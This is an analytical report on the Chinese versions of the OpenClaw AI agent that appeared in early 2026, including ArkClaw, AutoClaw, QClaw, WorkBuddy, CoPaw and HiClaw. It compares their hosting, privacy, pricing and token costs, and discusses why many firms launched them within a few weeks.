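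Prices are hard to compare because the firms were still running promotions. Samer reported that ArkClaw cost 9.9 yuan a month, or about €1.20. This looks like an introductory price, since BestHub's *One Subscription for All Top Chinese Coding Models* lists ByteDance's cheaper Coding Plan at 8.9 yuan for the first month and 40 yuan a month after that. ByteDance later stopped including ArkClaw with the more expensive Pro plan, according to the title of Volcengine's *Coding Plan Pro 套餐赠送 ArkClaw 活动下线公告* ("Notice of the end of the offer of ArkClaw with the Coding Plan Pro package").

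Use was also limited, even for subscribers. Kimi Claw draws on a membership credit, JVS Claw's closed test had a quota, and MaxClaw users received 200 free credits for each day they logged in. A few long tasks could use up such an allowance.

### What users gained and gave up

The clearest benefit of hosting was that the agent could keep working when the user's computer was off. It could, for example, prepare a news summary at 8:30 every morning even if the user's laptop was closed. Hosted copies could still stop working. Moonshot provides a restart button and an automatic repair function for when Kimi Claw stops responding, and Alibaba's cloud desktops went to sleep unless the customer changed the setting.

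Hosting the agent on a rented server also meant that a mistaken command could reach only what was on that server, and not the photographs or tax records on the user's own computer. Tencent gave this as a main reason to choose Lighthouse, and noted that the OpenClaw community advised against installing the software on a primary computer.

This protection covers the disk but not the accounts the user connects. A hosted agent with access to a mailbox can still send the wrong email or delete one the user wanted to keep. According to Caixin, Volcano Engine's own engineers cautioned that moving OpenClaw to the cloud doesn't remove the risk by itself. They called for isolated private networks, restricted environments for running the agent's tools, and logs of what it does.

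Hosting protects the user's files from the agent, while local installation keeps more of them away from the hosting company. Advice on privacy can therefore seem to conflict. Tencent labelled local installation as high-risk for data security, but *China's 'AI Lobster' Market Heats Up* (2026), a short buyer's guide from City News Service, recommended Youdao's LobsterAI and Alibaba's CoPaw to people who put data security first, because both could run locally. Local installation gives only partial protection if the language model still runs on a company's servers.

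With a hosted version, the company holds the agent's memory files, the user's uploaded documents and the credentials the agent needs. Alibaba's customers, for example, paste their API key and DingTalk client secret into Alibaba's program. The company also controls how long the data last. According to Samer, ByteDance deleted ArkClaw users' data within 24 hours of their subscriptions lapsing. Samer had a commercial reason to stress this, but anyone who depends on months of an agent's notes would want to check the rule and keep a backup.

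Users also gave up some control over the software. Alibaba tells Wuying customers not to upgrade OpenClaw themselves, because it has adapted the version it supplies and an upgrade could break the service. MiniMax presents automatic maintenance as an advantage of MaxClaw, and for beginners it probably is. But customers have to wait for the company to install each new version, including any security fixes.

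The biggest practical loss was access to local files. A hosted agent can't tidy a folder or find a contract on the user's laptop unless the user uploads the files or installs software that links the laptop to the server. Kimi Claw accepts uploads and can send files back, and ArkClaw has a cloud disk. MiniMax handled local files through Desktop Cowork, a separate feature of MiniMax Agent for Windows and macOS.

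People who already ran OpenClaw at home could install a free plugin from Moonshot and talk to their own copy through Kimi, without the paid membership that a hosted copy required. The agent ran on the home computer, with access to its files, and stopped when that computer was off. Kimi's *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds* shows that Moonshot later let new users choose between installing OpenClaw on their own computer to "manage local files" and installing it on a cloud server with "isolated data".

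## How did the versions for personal computers and phones work?

An agent that runs on the user's own computer can access her files without her having to upload them, but it stops when the computer is off. Most Chinese firms avoided this problem by running their agents in the cloud. According to LongPort, this also let them handle permissions and network settings for every user.

### AutoClaw

Zhipu's AutoClaw installs like any other desktop program. Datawhale's *One-Click Installation with AutoClaw*, a chapter of a free Chinese tutorial, gives the steps: download the installer, double-click it, register with a Chinese phone number, confirm a security guide and start typing. Users don't have to install Node.js or find an API key, because Zhipu supplies a model and charges for it in credits. New users received 2,000 credits and could buy more.

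The program underneath is recognisably OpenClaw. Its settings show the gateway's address and port, its working folder is inside one named ".openclaw-autoclaw", and a menu option imports a user's existing settings, conversations and skills from the original. Many of Zhipu's changes make the software easier to start using. For example, a short form replaces OpenClaw's "hatching" conversation and asks for the user's name and job, a name for the agent and the kinds of work it should do.

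AutoClaw also helps people who don't know what to ask for. It opens with four ready-made agents, which are a general assistant, a researcher, a monitor for scheduled reports and a browser agent. Three of them come with a written request that the user can complete or change. The monitor's request has blanks for a time of day and a stock ticker. The browser agent's request is for a desktop spreadsheet of the five most popular posts about lobsters on the social network Xiaohongshu, with each post's text, number of likes and top three comments. For jobs like this, AutoClaw uses Zhipu's own browser-control software, which, according to CnTechPost, can handle tasks that span several web pages.

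Datawhale counts 95 pre-installed skills, about 52 of which work immediately, so Zhipu's figure of more than 50 probably covers only those. The others presumably need another program or an account first.

The default model is Pony-Alpha-2, but users can switch to Zhipu's GLM-5, DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax or any other model with an API. Most of the hosted services offered less choice, but users who add an outside model here have to get an API key themselves.

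Users can also limit the agent to its working folder, which Datawhale recommends to prevent accidents. But the main reason to install an agent locally is to give it access to the user's own files. With the limit on, users have to copy files into the working folder before the agent can use them, which is not very different from uploading them to a server.

Zhipu claimed that AutoClaw was China's first one-click local version of OpenClaw. It launched before Tencent's QClaw, but Tencent was already testing the same idea. TechNode's *Tencent reportedly tests QClaw AI agent with one-click OpenClaw deployment* (2026) appeared on 9 March, the day before AutoClaw's launch.

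### QClaw and WorkBuddy

Only one of Tencent's two desktop agents, QClaw, was built on OpenClaw. Tencent's *OpenClaw and QClaw* (2026), a guide from late April, describes QClaw as a layer on top of OpenClaw. OpenClaw supplies the agent, its tools and the basic permissions. Tencent's layer adds the installer, a visual interface, security checks, links to chat apps and a set of expert agents. Users don't need to have OpenClaw already, but those who do can import their settings and agents.

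Lu reports in *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces* that QClaw's product lead, Shu Yu, said the agent took about two weeks to develop. This is plausible because most of the agent already existed. The developers came from the team behind Tencent's PC Manager, and TMTPost reports that QClaw used that program's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can access.

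QClaw attracted more attention than Tencent's other OpenClaw tools because people could control it from WeChat. On 18 March, Tencent moved this connection to a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, according to a headline summary on DoNews' *QClaw*. The mini-program could send and receive files. Tencent also added a gallery of ready-made skills that users could run with one tap.

#### Is WorkBuddy a version of OpenClaw?

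Reports disagree on whether Tencent's WorkBuddy is a version of OpenClaw. CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version of OpenClaw* (2026) called it "the Tencent version of OpenClaw". A day later, the same outlet's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026) described it only as compatible with skill packages. Caixin Global's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) described it as a rival agent.

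Tencent Cloud's *What is Workbuddy?* describes WorkBuddy as "independently developed by Tencent" and "fully compatible with Lobster Skills". WorkBuddy can therefore follow the same folders of instructions as OpenClaw, but Tencent wrote the program that reads them.

"Compatible agent" is the right label for WorkBuddy, and the product's history supports it. *The desktop Agent of TENCENT Cloud is a form of subtraction* (Huang, 2026) reports that WorkBuddy comes from the team behind CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming assistant, and uses the same infrastructure. More than 2,000 Tencent employees were already using WorkBuddy when the company announced internal testing on 6 February, only a week after OpenClaw took its final name. This information all comes from Tencent, directly or through reporters, but the company openly advertised QClaw as built on OpenClaw, so it had no obvious reason to hide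 the same fact about WorkBuddy.

OpenClaw's tools can access the whole computer by default, but WorkBuddy works only in folders the user has authorized, and the user can withdraw permission later. Huang saw this as a deliberate limit for office workers who worry about what an agent might break.

Within those folders, WorkBuddy can run several agents at once and show their progress on one screen. TechNode's *Tencent launches OpenClaw-like workplace AI agent WorkBuddy* (2026) lists finding information, writing reports and drafting text among its tasks. In its marketing, Tencent Cloud claims more specific results, such as a 20-page research presentation in three minutes, or an expense sheet for 45 invoices in five minutes instead of two hours. Tencent does not say how many errors the expense sheet contained, which matters more than the time if someone has to check all 45 invoices again.

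### From the phone to the computer and back

WeChat's own team built a third connection, ClawBot, for people who already run OpenClaw. *OpenClaw 接入微信* ("Connecting OpenClaw to WeChat"), a Chinese tutorial, explains how to set it up on an iPhone with WeChat 8.0.70 or later. The user opens the plugin menu in WeChat's settings, copies a command, runs it in the terminal of the computer that has OpenClaw, and scans the QR code that appears. ClawBot solves the problem of the missing Chinese chat app, but users still have to use the command line once.

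Suppose a user is on a train and needs a spreadsheet from her computer at home. OpenClaw's *微信* ("WeChat") and Tencent's *openclaw weixin*, the plugin's technical description, show how the request travels:

1. She writes to the bot in WeChat, and the message goes to Tencent's servers.
2. The plugin on her home computer keeps asking those servers for new messages. Each request stays open until a message arrives or the time runs out, a method called long polling. Since the computer makes the connection, she doesn't have to open her home network to the internet.
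3. The plugin converts the message into OpenClaw's standard format and passes it to the gateway, which applies the usual check on who may give the agent orders.
4. The agent runs its normal loop until it has found the spreadsheet.
5. The gateway hands the answer to the plugin. The plugin uploads the spreadsheet to Tencent's servers, and it appears in her chat.

The plugin also handles pictures, voice messages and video. Its declared support covers only direct chats, so people can't count on using the agent in family or work groups.

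QClaw and WorkBuddy offer the same round trip without the terminal. Tencent's *Claw Remote Control*, the guide to this feature in WorkBuddy, warns that the computer must be on and WorkBuddy running. At launch, Tencent Cloud's instructions covered WeCom, QQ, Feishu and DingTalk. The later guide lists nine platforms, including ClawBot, which let people control WorkBuddy from WeChat too. For ordinary users, this removed much of the practical difference between Tencent's two products.

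A command sent this way passes through Tencent's servers even if the agent runs at home. So does any file the agent sends back.

### How much OpenClaw is in CoPaw and HiClaw?

CoPaw and HiClaw both come from Alibaba. CoPaw is a separate agent, while HiClaw contains OpenClaw.

AgentScope's *QwenPaw vs OpenClaw* compares OpenClaw with CoPaw, which was later renamed QwenPaw. OpenClaw is written mainly in TypeScript and uses an agent program called Pi. CoPaw is written in Python and uses AgentScope, its own team's software for building agents. The two programs do much the same job but have different cores. If the team's description is accurate, this settles the main doubt about how to classify CoPaw.

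It is less clear whether every OpenClaw skill works in CoPaw. Some of HiClaw's agents can be copies of CoPaw, and HiClaw's agents can fetch skills from a public library called skills.sh. This suggests that the skill formats are similar, but a skill that depends on one of OpenClaw's own tools could still fail in CoPaw.

CoPaw was not especially easy for beginners to install. According to its package page, CoPaw (2026), users could install it with typed commands, run it on a rented server or download a desktop app that was still in testing in April. Mac users had to override a warning that Apple could not check the app for malicious software. Users also needed an API key unless they ran the language model on their own computers.

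CoPaw is a good choice for privacy because users can download a model through a program such as Ollama and run it on their own computer. QClaw and AutoClaw normally send the text of each request to hosted models, although Tencent describes QClaw's use of the cloud as minimal and, according to AutoClaw's settings, all data is stored locally. Running a local model requires a sufficiently powerful computer, and a small model may perform worse on long tasks.

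The main practical differences between the desktop agents are below.

| Product | Models | Control from a phone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoClaw | Pony-Alpha-2 by default; others with an API key | Feishu or Lark; others with more setup | Datawhale |
| QClaw | Kimi, MiniMax and others | WeChat and QQ | TechNode |
| WorkBuddy | Hunyuan, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax | Workplace apps and QQ at launch; WeChat later | TechNode and Tencent |
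| CoPaw | Cloud models with an API key, or models on the computer itself | DingTalk, Feishu, WeChat, QQ and others | CoPaw |

#### HiClaw

HiClaw is for people who want several agents to work together. The team behind Higress, an Alibaba program that passes requests from software to language models, built it from OpenClaw, Higress, shared file storage and a chat server, according to Cheng and Wang's *Team Edition OpenClaw*. Higress' *HiClaw Introduction* confirms that OpenClaw comes pre-installed and runs the main agent. The developers updated this copy of OpenClaw in April, according to AgentScope's *hiclaw v1.1.0*.

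The user gives a job to a "manager" agent, which divides it among "workers". To build a website, for example, the manager might create one worker for the pages and another for the database, each with its own skills and memory. The agents exchange messages about the work in a chat room, where the user can read everything and interrupt. A worker calls the language model only when a message mentions that worker by name. Without that rule, every message in the room could set off a paid call for every agent.

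The workers also never hold the user's real API keys, which stay in Higress. They get a limited credential that only lets them send requests through Higress.

Cheng and Wang calculate that this arrangement could cut costs by 80%. Their example has three programming tasks of 50,000 tokens each and ten research tasks of 100,000 tokens each. If every task uses a model that costs $3 per million tokens, the total is $3.45. If the research uses a model that costs $0.25 per million, the total falls to $0.70. The whole saving comes from using the cheaper model for research. The calculation assumes that this model does the work well enough and uses no more tokens. It also leaves out the tokens the manager would use.

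From version 1.0.4, users could choose CoPaw instead of OpenClaw for the workers. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Open Sources "OpenClaw" Combo Is Here* puts memory use at about 500 MB for an OpenClaw worker and 150 MB for a CoPaw worker, a reduction of 70%, though it also gives CoPaw's use as one-fifth of OpenClaw's. The developers had to write about 230 lines of code to translate OpenClaw's settings into CoPaw's, which is further evidence that CoPaw is a different program.

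HiClaw's developers released its code on 4 March, according to a copy of the project's GitHub page. If a toolkit for programmers counts as a product, Alibaba had a version that ran OpenClaw's code before 10 March, as well as servers with the original software. That would slightly change the count of firms before 10 March, but not the late-March total, which already includes Alibaba for JVS Claw.

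### What can a phone agent do that an app can't?

Phone operating systems keep apps separate from one another. An ordinary app can use its own files and whatever else the owner allows, such as contacts or location, but it usually can't read another app's messages or press another app's buttons.

Android's accessibility features, which exist mainly to help people with disabilities, let an approved app read the screen and tap on the owner's behalf. An agent that works this way depends on what the screen shows, so it can fail when a button moves or a pop-up appears. Android may also close the app to save battery.

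A phone's maker can give its own agent much deeper access, connecting it directly to the calendar, messages, settings and files and letting it keep running in the background. If a text message arrived about a delayed train, for example, the agent could read it, move the evening's calendar entry and set the heating at home to start later, without opening three apps.

According to Cheng, the tasks of Xiaomi's miclaw include travel planning, schedule management and control of smart-home devices. Xiaomi has an advantage in smart-home control because it also sells many of the devices.

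An agent with access to the operating system still can't order a meal or a taxi unless the company that runs the service cooperates or the agent taps through the app as a person would. Lu reported in March that Tencent was trying another route by developing an agent inside WeChat that could use the app's millions of mini-programs, from ride-hailing to groceries. A company source told Lu that the main difficulties were security, access controls and stability for more than a billion users.

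#### Is miclaw related to OpenClaw at all?

Zhang counts miclaw as a version of OpenClaw, but the two may share only the idea and the lobster nickname. Xiaomi had little need for OpenClaw's code because it had its own model, could use the phone's functions as tools and didn't need an outside chat app. It would still have needed a loop that sends requests to the model and carries out the actions it returns, but every agent has one and Xiaomi could have written its own.

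Xiaomi may have reused some of OpenClaw's code. If so, the licence would require it to include OpenClaw's copyright notice, which would be much better evidence of reuse than the name or the choice of model.

Even less is known about Huawei's Xiaoyi Claw. Huawei's existing voice assistant is also called Xiaoyi, so the new agent may be an extension of it. City News Service recommends the product for scheduling and documents to people who own several devices with HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. They could, for example, use a phone to ask the agent for a file on a tablet. An agent could do all of this without OpenClaw's code.

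### Youdao, 360, Meituan and JD

Reports give little detail about how Youdao's LobsterAI and 360's NamiClaw work inside, and Zhang names no product from Meituan.

In March, JD also sold a remote installation service for OpenClaw. Customers got the same program as people who installed it themselves.

Many smaller sellers offered the same help. Cheng found prices of 50 to 300 yuan ($7 to $40) for remote installation on Chinese shopping sites, and about 500 yuan for an in-person visit. LongPort reported charges from hundreds to thousands of yuan. Customers still had to pay for the model's tokens, and if a later change broke the software, they had to fix it themselves or hire someone again. A free installer such as AutoClaw's therefore competed directly with these sellers.

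### Which product worked best?

The published comparisons don't explain how the versions for personal computers and phones worked. City News Service's guide of 11 March matches products to types of user, recommending ArkClaw and Huawei's Xiaoyi for office work, and Baidu's OpenClaw service and Kimi Claw for research. It doesn't describe any test tasks or results. Xiaoyi Claw was still in a closed test that day, so most readers could not have tried it.

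Tencent's comparison of OpenClaw and QClaw is even less useful as a test. It gives the setup time as "hours to days" for OpenClaw and minutes for QClaw, but Tencent was selling QClaw and doesn't explain how it arrived at the figures. Alibaba Cloud's figures for memory use are more precise, but they don't measure whether a program carries out tasks such as sending email correctly.

A fair test would give each agent the same tasks on the same computer, such as sorting a folder of 100 files, filling in a spreadsheet from ten receipts and finding a changed appointment in an inbox. The tester would record how many tasks each agent finished correctly, how often a person had to help and how many tokens it used. If the software allows it, the tester would also repeat the test with the same model in each product. Otherwise, a good result for AutoClaw might only reflect the quality of the Pony-Alpha-2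 model.

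## Why did so many firms act within a few weeks?

The firms disclosed little about their motives, which must mostly be inferred from what they sold, which chat apps they connected, and when usage and subsidies rose. The best-supported reasons are commercial. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, which benefits any firm that sells models or servers. People might also come to give all their commands through one agent, and the firms that own chat apps or make phones had the most to lose if that agent belonged to another firm. Fear of rivals probably helps explain why so many launches fell in the same week of March. Government encouragement explains little about the first products, because most of the OpenClaw subsidies came after them.

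These products also cost little to build. OpenClaw's code was free, and Moonshot and Tencent's QClaw team each seem to have built a product in about two weeks, so a firm could try the idea without being sure it would make money.

### Why agents use so many tokens

OpenClaw resends the whole record of a task at every step. Companies such as Moonshot AI bill for the input and output of every call, so the customer pays for the same text many times.

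Take an illustrative task, without caching (a discount for repeated text). It starts with 20,000 tokens of context, each step adds 3,000 more, and the task takes 30 steps. The model reads 20,000 tokens on the first call, 23,000 on the second and 107,000 on the thirtieth. The total is:

30 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29) = 600,000 + 3,000 × 435 = 1,905,000 tokens

Only 107,000 of these tokens are new text. The other 1.8 million are repeats, and their number grows faster than the number of steps. Doubling the task to 60 steps would raise the total to 6.51 million tokens, 3.4 times as many.

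Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens for Kimi K2.5, according to its *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing*. The price tracker *सार्वजनिक LLM API मूल्य* ("Public LLM API prices") recorded the same rate on 28 March 2026. Anthropic charged $5 for Claude Opus 4.6, the model OpenClaw had recommended in February, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Anthropic's rate doubles for prompts above 200,000 tokens, but no call in this example is that long.

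| | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.60 | $5.00 |
| Input cost of the task, without caching | $1.14 | $9.53 |
| Price per million cached input tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Input cost with the best possible caching | $0.24 | $1.43, plus storage |

The table leaves out the model's own output, which costs more per token than the input but is much shorter. If the model wrote 500 of the 3,000 tokens added at each step, output would add less than 5 cents with Kimi and about 38 cents with Opus.

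Caching makes a bigger difference. The model company stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. In the best case the customer pays the full rate for only the 107,000 new tokens. Opus then costs about six times as much as Kimi, compared with eight times without caching.

Other comparisons give a wider range. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites estimates that Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, puts one gap at more than 170-fold by comparing DeepSeek's V3.2, at $0.42 per million output tokens, with a Claude Opus price of $75. This is too high, because Opus 4.6 cost $25, which makes the gap about 60-fold.

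CFR also estimates that an agent can need five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation. This may be low, since CFR gives hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens for an agent's task and thousands for a chat. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) cites a figure of up to 50 million tokens a day for heavy users. At the uncached input rates above, 50 million tokens would cost $30 with Kimi and $250 with Opus.

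A company that bills by the token can earn as much from one person with a busy agent as from many chatbot users. The low prices of Chinese models also made people more likely to leave an agent running.

### Who profited from the demand?

Cloud companies could earn money even if the customer chose another firm's model. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) reports that Tencent, ByteDance and others offered free installation and tutorials to attract cloud customers. According to China Innovation Watch, Tencent describes the OpenClaw cloud app as free in its documentation, then states in the next line that it bills for servers and API calls by use.

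Some of the cheap offers seem intended to win customers who would later pay for servers and tokens. DingTalk gave OpenClaw users unlimited calls to its API until 31 March, and Alibaba Cloud advertised deployment from $1.40, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese Tech Giants Expand OpenClaw Access Amid "Lobster Fever"*. Neither offer would make much money by itself.

#### Usage on OpenRouter

Model companies had public evidence of demand before most of the launches. OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers use many companies' models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model processes.

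In the week of 9–15 February, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 4.12 trillion tokens and US models 2.94 trillion, according to Deep News' *China's AI Token Usage Surpasses US for the First Time*. It was the first week the Chinese total was higher. A week later, the totals were 5.16 trillion and 2.7 trillion. HSBC had found a Chinese lead slightly earlier, in early February, but it counted only the nine leading models, Gordon reports.

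Press reports often cite a Chinese share of 61% on OpenRouter. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported this figure on 25 February. It is a share of the tokens processed by the ten most-used models, not of all tokens on the platform. According to China Innovation Watch, Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of those 8.7 trillion tokens. China Innovation Watch dates the totals to 24 February, but they almost certainly cover a week, because Yang puts the whole platform's traffic at about 3 trillion tokens a day.

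According to Yang's figures, Chinese models processed 12.96 trillion of OpenRouter's 27 trillion tokens between 30 March and 5 April, and US models processed 3.03 trillion. The Chinese share was 48% of all traffic, or 81% of the combined Chinese and US traffic. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that in July Chinese models took the top five places and carried more than 60% of the platform's traffic, a majority by either measure.

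Chinese models took the lead before ArkClaw, AutoClaw, QClaw and MaxClaw were released, so those products cannot have caused it. Kimi Claw came out on 15 February, the last day of the first week in which Chinese models were ahead. The more likely causes are the original OpenClaw, other agents and programming tools. Gülen attributes the rise of MiniMax's M2.5, which processed 2.45 trillion tokens in one week, to coding. Many customers were outside China. Yang quotes OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that US companies use Chinese models unusually often to run agents.

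This fits the first explanation well. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu could see in February that agents were using many of their tokens, and a simpler product might bring in people who couldn't install OpenClaw themselves. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to demand inside China, because its 3 trillion tokens a day were about 2% of the 140 trillion that China's National Data Administration reported for the country in March.

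#### Doubao and the missing tokens

Most of the Chinese total came from ByteDance. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March, a thousand times as many as at their launch in May 2024. The number of companies that had used more than a trillion tokens in total on Volcano Engine rose from 100 at the end of 2025 to 140.

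CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) cites a lower, slightly earlier figure from the Chinese outlet LatePost, which reported on 25 March that calls to models on Volcano Engine had passed 100 trillion tokens a day, after growing by more than 60% in under two months. The two figures are compatible, since both are thresholds ByteDance had passed.

It is unclear how much of this came from OpenClaw. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, credited both agents and AI video. Caixin's *ByteDance's Volcengine Powers AI Growth with OpenClaw Partnership* (2026) links the record to demand from developers, but Yang considers video the main driver. Yang estimates that a single AI-generated video can use tens of millions of tokens, at least five times as many as the 30-step task above. ByteDance's new video model, Seedance 2.0, had gone viral after the Spring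 Festival Gala in February, so Doubao's token use would probably have grown quickly that month even without OpenClaw.

ByteDance's revenue target is better evidence that agents mattered to the company. According to LatePost's report, Volcano Engine had planned to earn more than 10 billion yuan ($1.45 billion) from model services in 2026, but raised the target because of the popularity of agents and the release of new models. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) reports that Doubao's use kept growing after the craze, reaching 180 trillion tokens a day in June.

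#### Revenue at the model companies

Moonshot quickly earned money from the extra use. TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge* (2026) reported on 24 February that the company had earned more in the previous 20 days than in all of 2025, and that overseas revenue had overtaken domestic revenue. TechNode did not name its sources, but KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* reported that Moonshot told investors the same about overseas revenue. The number of paying users worldwide also quadrupled after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5.

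In early March, Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). This measure projects current subscriptions and other regular income over a year, so Moonshot had not yet earned the money. Capacity was short enough that some business customers committed tens of millions of dollars to get priority.

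K2.5 and OpenClaw became popular at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. K2.5 was good and cheap, and would have sold to programmers without OpenClaw. But China Innovation Watch reports that K2.5 also became OpenClaw's default free model, so many developers probably discovered it through the agent.

MiniMax also grew quickly early in the year, with annualised recurring revenue rising 50% in two months to $150 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax shares surge in Hong Kong as OpenClaw boom drives token usage* (2026). It needed the money, having made a net loss of $1.8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $79 million, over 70% of which came from abroad, according to Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (2026). Gordon also gives an adjusted loss of $250 million, which probably better reflects how the business performed. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue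 of 724 million.

Selling tokens is reason enough for these two companies to have released an agent. It explains Tencent's release less well, because QClaw, its most talked-about product, let people use Kimi and MiniMax, so part of the revenue went to other firms. Xiaomi has its own models but earns much of its money from devices. The agent's position on the user's screen explains Tencent's and Xiaomi's releases better than token sales do.

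### Who receives the user's commands?

A person who wants a taxi usually opens a taxi app. If she asks an agent instead, the agent's maker may influence which taxi company gets the order, and she may stop opening other apps. Chinese technology companies call a product where people start such tasks an entry point, and WeChat is already one.

Sun (2026) argues in *OpenClaw Ignites "Battle of the Titans" in China* that the large firms released agents mainly to control the next entry point. In Sun's view, OpenClaw's free code attracts developers, while the links to WeCom, Feishu or DingTalk keep customers with one company. Sun is a commentator who quotes no one from the firms and wrongly treats OpenClaw as a project that began in China. The argument still fits the products. QClaw connected to WeChat and QQ, ArkClaw worked most closely with Feishu, and Alibaba promoted OpenClaw through DingTalk.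 Xiaomi, Honor and Huawei put agents into their devices.

However, the firms did not shut each other out. Tencent's WorkBuddy worked with Feishu and DingTalk at launch, and Tencent Cloud's control panel also connected to both. This suggests that Tencent was not only trying to keep people inside its own apps. One possible reason is that companies already using Feishu would not switch to WeCom just to get an agent. Another is regulation. According to CFR, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology campaigned against the "walled gardens" of Tencent and Alibaba in 2021, and could eventually require them to open further to agents.

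#### Tencent's position

Tencent had the most to gain. Its chatbot, Yuanbao, trailed ByteDance's Doubao, with 109 million users to Doubao's 315 million, according to figures from The Information that Gordon cites. But WeChat had more than a billion monthly users. If they could reach an agent as a WeChat contact, Tencent would not have to persuade them to download another chatbot.

The Information describes Tencent's work on OpenClaw as an attempt to lose its reputation as a laggard in AI. In March alone, Tencent introduced eight applications and services based on OpenClaw. Shuyu Zhang, a newly hired product manager, became fascinated by OpenClaw in January and soon proposed QClaw. Zhang is probably the product lead whom Lu calls Shu Yu.

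This account suggests that QClaw started with one enthusiastic employee and that Tencent's management saw its usefulness later. Several teams were developing products at the same time, including two desktop agents that did similar jobs. With a single plan for controlling the entry point, Tencent would probably have released fewer products.

WeChat gave Tencent an advantage that was hard to buy, but Tencent did not need OpenClaw to use that advantage because it was already developing its own agent inside WeChat. OpenClaw's main attraction was speed, since it already worked and people were asking for it by name.

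### Rivals and investors

Sun also attributes the rush to fear of missing out, as some firms had missed their chance in the early mobile internet. Fear is hard to prove from outside, but there is some evidence for it in how early firms announced their products. Several, including miclaw, QClaw and Xiaoyi Claw, were still being tested at the time. Their makers were in a hurry to show they had an agent, even if most people could not use it yet.

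Zhipu was watching Tencent. After Tencent's free installation day drew a long queue, Zhipu advertised AutoClaw on WeChat as a free trial with no need to wait in line, according to China Daily's *Tencent, Zhipu shares jump on AI agents tapping into OpenClaw* (2026). That same afternoon, Tencent announced that it was testing QClaw.

The launch dates alone are weaker evidence of rivalry. All the firms learned about OpenClaw in late January, and the Lunar New Year holiday interrupted work in mid-February. If engineers started when they returned and needed two or three weeks, many products would have been ready in early March even if the firms had ignored one another. Rivalry explains the unfinished launches and the advertising better than it explains the timing.

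Fear is also hard to separate from ordinary business sense, because a rival's launch is both a threat and a sign that the rival expects to find customers. Moonshot and MiniMax had released hosted versions in February and were reporting fast growth by early March, which gave slower firms a good reason to follow.

#### What happened to share prices on 10 March

Investors rewarded the companies they associated with OpenClaw. On Tuesday 10 March, Tencent's shares rose by 7.3% in Hong Kong, their best day in a year, and Zhipu's by 13%, according to China Daily. Jiang's *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* reports that MiniMax's shares rose by 22.37% that day to HK$1,220, after rising by 23.77% on Monday.

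OpenClaw does not explain all of these gains, since the whole market rose that day because President Trump had suggested that the war in the Middle East could end soon. RTHK's *HK, mainland stocks rebound from lows with surge* (2026) reports rises of 2.17% for the Hang Seng Index and 2.4% for Hong Kong's technology index. Subtracting the technology index's rise leaves gains of about 5 percentage points for Tencent, 11 for Zhipu and 20 for MiniMax. This adjustment is rough, as some shares normally move more than the index.

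Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares were also volatile before AutoClaw. On 20 February, Zhipu's rose by 42.7% and MiniMax's by 14.5%, according to Interactive Brokers' *Hong Kong Slides On Lack of Mainland Buyers* (2026). Zhipu's 13% rise on the day it launched a product was therefore not exceptional. Tencent's 7% rise is more interesting because such a large company seldom gains that much in a day, and because it followed the release of WorkBuddy, which Citigroup called a "potential inflection point" for agents in China.

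One day's prices can show that investors welcomed the news, or at least weren't put off by it, but not how much an agent would earn. It is also impossible to tell from them how much of the movement was due to WorkBuddy rather than QClaw, the war or plain enthusiasm. Early gains can also fade quickly. MiniMax's shares rose 51% over Monday and Tuesday, but Gordon's report of 14 March puts the gain since the weekend at only 27.4%, so about half of it had disappeared.

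The rally also came too late to explain the first launches, although it could have encouraged later ones. By 10 March, MiniMax was worth about $49 billion, more than Baidu, whose 2025 revenue was more than 230 times larger. Baidu launched DuClaw the next day. The product must already have been in preparation, so the rally didn't cause it, but any listed company that still had no agent would now have to explain why to its shareholders.

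Private companies also had investors to impress. Moonshot was raising more than $700 million in February, and TechNode reports that Alibaba and Tencent were helping to lead the round. Both firms competed with Moonshot's Kimi Claw, but as shareholders they would gain a little whenever their customers bought tokens from Moonshot.

### Did the government start it?

Several local governments offered money for OpenClaw projects in March, and Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, made the most detailed offer. The Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* ("Measures of Longgang District, Shenzhen, to support the development of OpenClaw and OPC") was a draft for public comment. OPC stands for "one-person company", a business that one founder runs with the help of AI. *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), also from the district government, dates the draft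 to 7 March.

The draft proposed several kinds of support:

- Platforms that set up "lobster service areas" and install OpenClaw for free could receive a subsidy.
- Developers could get up to 2 million yuan ($290,000) for contributing important code, publishing skills for Longgang's main industries or connecting OpenClaw to robots and similar devices.
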